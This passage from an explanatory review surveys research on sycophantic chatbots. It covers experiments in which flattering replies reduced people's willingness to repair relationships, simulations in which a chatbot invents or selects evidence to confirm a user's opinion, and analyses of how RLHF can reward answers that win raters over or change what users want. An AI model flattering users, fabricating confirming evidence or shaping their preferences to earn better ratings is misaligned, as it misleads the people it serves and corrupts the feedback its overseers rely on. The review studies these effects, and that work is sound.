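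The network amplified the bias because the judgements were noisy. When the team trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced the bias exactly. When the labels were random apart from the same bias, it labelled every group sad, because the more common label was the best guess available. User ratings are noisy too, so a slight bias towards flattery might grow in the same way, though this experiment involved neither ratings nor a chatbot.

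In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while working with one that guessed too high raised their estimates by about 2 points. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less. People who don't notice a shift in their own judgement can't allow for it when they rate an answer.

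Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the network on the last group's judgements, so their experiment covers only one turn of the loop. They also didn't test how long the learned bias lasted.

### Advice after a quarrel

Ratings enter the picture in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's behaviour. In a third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. These are the differences between people who got the sycophantic replies and people who got the critical ones:

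| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were 13% more willing to use the same assistant again for similar questions. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reinforce the replies that had made people less willing to apologise.

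Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers told them it came from an AI, but the reply changed their judgement just as much.

The comparison may overstate the effect of flattery. According to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, the critical assistant in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap could therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers had considered a neutral assistant but found that people often took its replies as approval. The live chats also had no independent verdict on who was right, so some participants may have had good reason to feel confident.

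### Three weeks of agreeable advice

A longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral assistant. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The assistant kept no memory between conversations, so any cumulative effect had to come from changes in the user.

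People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood by it as the weeks passed. By the team's measure, they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral assistant. Their preference for friends' and family's advice over the AI's was 0.37 points weaker. They were also less satisfied with their real social contacts, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

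Several expected harms did not appear. Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on intellectual humility, time spent with other people or how far participants rated themselves above average. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not increase blame towards the other person or make participants worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues' results differed, perhaps partly because they used a harsher comparison, although the two studies asked different questions.

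The clearest change was in expectations. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a problem with an assistant and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. After talking to the sycophantic version of the assistant, they expected it to take more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

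A user whose expectations have risen this way might rate a candid critique lower than she would have a month earlier. That would complete the feedback loop between answers and ratings, but none of these experiments tested it. Testing it would require giving people a candid assistant after weeks with a flattering one, then comparing their ratings with those of people who had used a candid assistant throughout.

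### How an ideal reasoner can go wrong

Flattery may seem to work only on people who want to believe it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show that it can also mislead an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who gives every piece of evidence exactly the weight that probability theory requires. Their model concerns a single yes-or-no question, such as whether an essay's argument holds together. Suppose it doesn't, and the user starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

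1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that the argument holds, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
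4. The user updates her belief as if every report were a truthful random pick.

Each report that the argument holds multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more reports in favour than against, she is over 99% sure of something false. As she becomes surer, she states that opinion more often, so sycophantic replies confirm it more often and make her surer still.

The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Users almost never became 99% sure of the false answer with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with one that always flattered them. Even π = 0.1 made a measurable difference. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also misled people, but less often, because the evidence it invented didn't depend on the user's opinion.

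Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. The first was to let the chatbot report only true evidence, but it could still choose the evidence that suited the user. The second was to warn the user that the chatbot might flatter her, so that she could estimate how often it did and discount its reports. She was then much harder to mislead, but flattery still raised her risk when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery became so obvious that the risk fell again. Selective truths misled warned users more effectively than inventions did, probably because they are harder to detect.

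Chandra and colleagues argue that real people can hardly do better than an ideal reasoner, but this holds only if both have the same information. The simulated user's only source is the chatbot, while a real user can, for example, show an essay to a friend.

The model comes with no human data, but an experiment has tested a closely related mechanism on people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a chatbot that gives examples fitting the user's current guess. They prove that such examples make each ideal reasoner surer of her own guess but, averaged over many reasoners, bring beliefs no closer to the truth.

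They then asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and an AI agent gave them another sequence, for three rounds in all. The rule was simply that all three numbers are even. These are the shares who found it:

| How the agent chose its sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% |
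| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

Someone who guesses that a rule is "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 learns nothing new but feels confirmed. Ordinary GPT-5.1 did no better than an agent told to confirm people's guesses. However, the difference between confirming and contradicting a guess was not statistically significant, so the experiment supports showing people independent examples more than it supports disagreeing with them. A writer might therefore ask the assistant to summarise an essay's argument before telling it what the argument is supposed to be.

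### A population that hears its own echo

The same double counting can happen to a whole population. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that people and a model who learn from each other will eventually settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. In their mathematical version, everybody is trying to estimate the same number:

1. Each user makes her own noisy observations.
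2. The model combines all the users' current beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁. This stands for training on their preferences.
3. The model announces the result, and each user adds it to her own observations with a weight λ₂, as if it were independent evidence.
4. The users' updated beliefs go back to the model.

Part of what a user hears from the model is her own earlier opinion, so she counts it twice. For *n* users, the outcome depends on *n* × λ₁ × λ₂, which measures how much of the group's confidence returns to it after passing through the model once. If this product is below 1, the repeated opinions lose influence and the observations determine what users believe. If it is above 1, the influence of repeated opinions grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so errors in the earliest observations are never corrected. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when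 the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both just above 0.1.

The theorem shows that the group won't settle on exactly the right number, but not how far off it will be. It also assumes that users never talk to each other and never realise that the model is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues add that people give each opinion less weight when the crowd is larger, so a huge user base doesn't guarantee lock-in. Fact-checking, and whatever a model learns from sources other than its users, would also make lock-in less likely.

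The data are suggestive at best. In a simulation, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. The group moved to one extreme on each of four controversial topics. This shift may partly reflect how language models respond to instructions to trust an authority.

The team also looked for falling variety in what people wrote to ChatGPT in the WildChat logs. On moral, political and religious subjects, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer model version. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When the researchers followed the most active users, all six measures pointed downwards after updates, but only two results were significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence, and a narrower range of subjects does not show that users share a false belief.

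### Which version of the user to satisfy

If answers can change what people want, "satisfy the user" no longer has a single meaning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if a system led him to believe in them.

The essay example can have the same structure. Suppose the user starts out wanting candour. She values a candid critique at 0 and a flattering one at −1. A single flattering critique gives her a taste for praise, and from then on she values flattery at +1. An assistant is going to write ten critiques for her:

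| Whose preferences judge all ten | Ten flattering critiques | Ten candid critiques |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time of each critique | +8 | 0 |
| The user's at the start | −10 | 0 |
| The user's at the end | +10 | 0 |

Suppose a user dislikes flattery at first but comes to like it, so she rates one flattering answer badly and the next nine well. A system that maximises her satisfaction at the time of each answer will flatter her, because the nine good ratings outweigh the bad one. Flattery does even better if all ten answers are judged by her final preferences, and does badly only if they are judged by her original ones.

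Keeping to the original preferences has its own cost, because people also change their minds for good reasons. If the user had started out wanting praise and learned to value criticism, the table would look the same with the two columns swapped, and most people would call that good teaching. The numbers can't show which kind of influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI system and find a weakness in each:

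| Preferences the system tries to satisfy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | Rewards changing her early so that she is easier to please later |
| Those she ends up with | Ignores what she wanted before, which leaves the most room for manipulation |
| Those she started with | Holds her to old wishes and can leave her unhappy with the result |
| Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her improve them and can still reward influence |
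| Her current ones, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often allows the system to do almost nothing |
| Her current ones, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All those she could come to have, none of which may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

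They liken ordinary RLHF to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Training therefore rewards an answer for winning the rater over by flattery or by sounding authoritative. Social-media feeds that maximise clicks over time resemble the first row.

Asking people for a second rating once they know the outcome, as the shopping experiment in *RLHS* did, helps when they lacked information the first time. It helps less when the assistant has changed what they care about, because the second rating reflects those changed preferences. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can resolve this problem, but note that people help one another acceptably without one.

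### Users who don't want flattery

Real users are less passive than those in these models. Their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed sycophancy discounted what the chatbot said, as they would with a human "yes man", while others accepted the sycophancy or even liked it. Two men whose chatbots had drawn them into delusions came to suspect that the chatbots were flattering them, but carried on.

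People who can compare assistants are divided over whether they prefer a sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, then choose one to keep talking to. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45.4% chose the neutral or challenging version.

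Ratings don't always favour flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants disliked their heavily sycophantic chatbot, whereas Cheng and colleagues used one that agreed only as much as commercial models do. People may like agreement until it becomes obvious. If so, ratings would stop the most obvious flattery and reward the subtler kind.

The choice among three assistants is the closest any of these experiments came to letting people switch products. Asking an assistant to "be more critical" is easier than switching and does change its next answer, but it may not fully undo the effects of training. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained partly on validation-seekers became more lenient even towards people who had asked for honesty.

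Resistance also has to reach the developer to affect later models. Complaints from users who dislike flattery push training away from it, but if those users quietly leave, their ratings disappear from the data. Suppose 54.6% of a product's raters prefer the flattering assistant and half of the others stop using it. The share of remaining raters who prefer flattery then rises to about 71%, although nobody has changed their mind.
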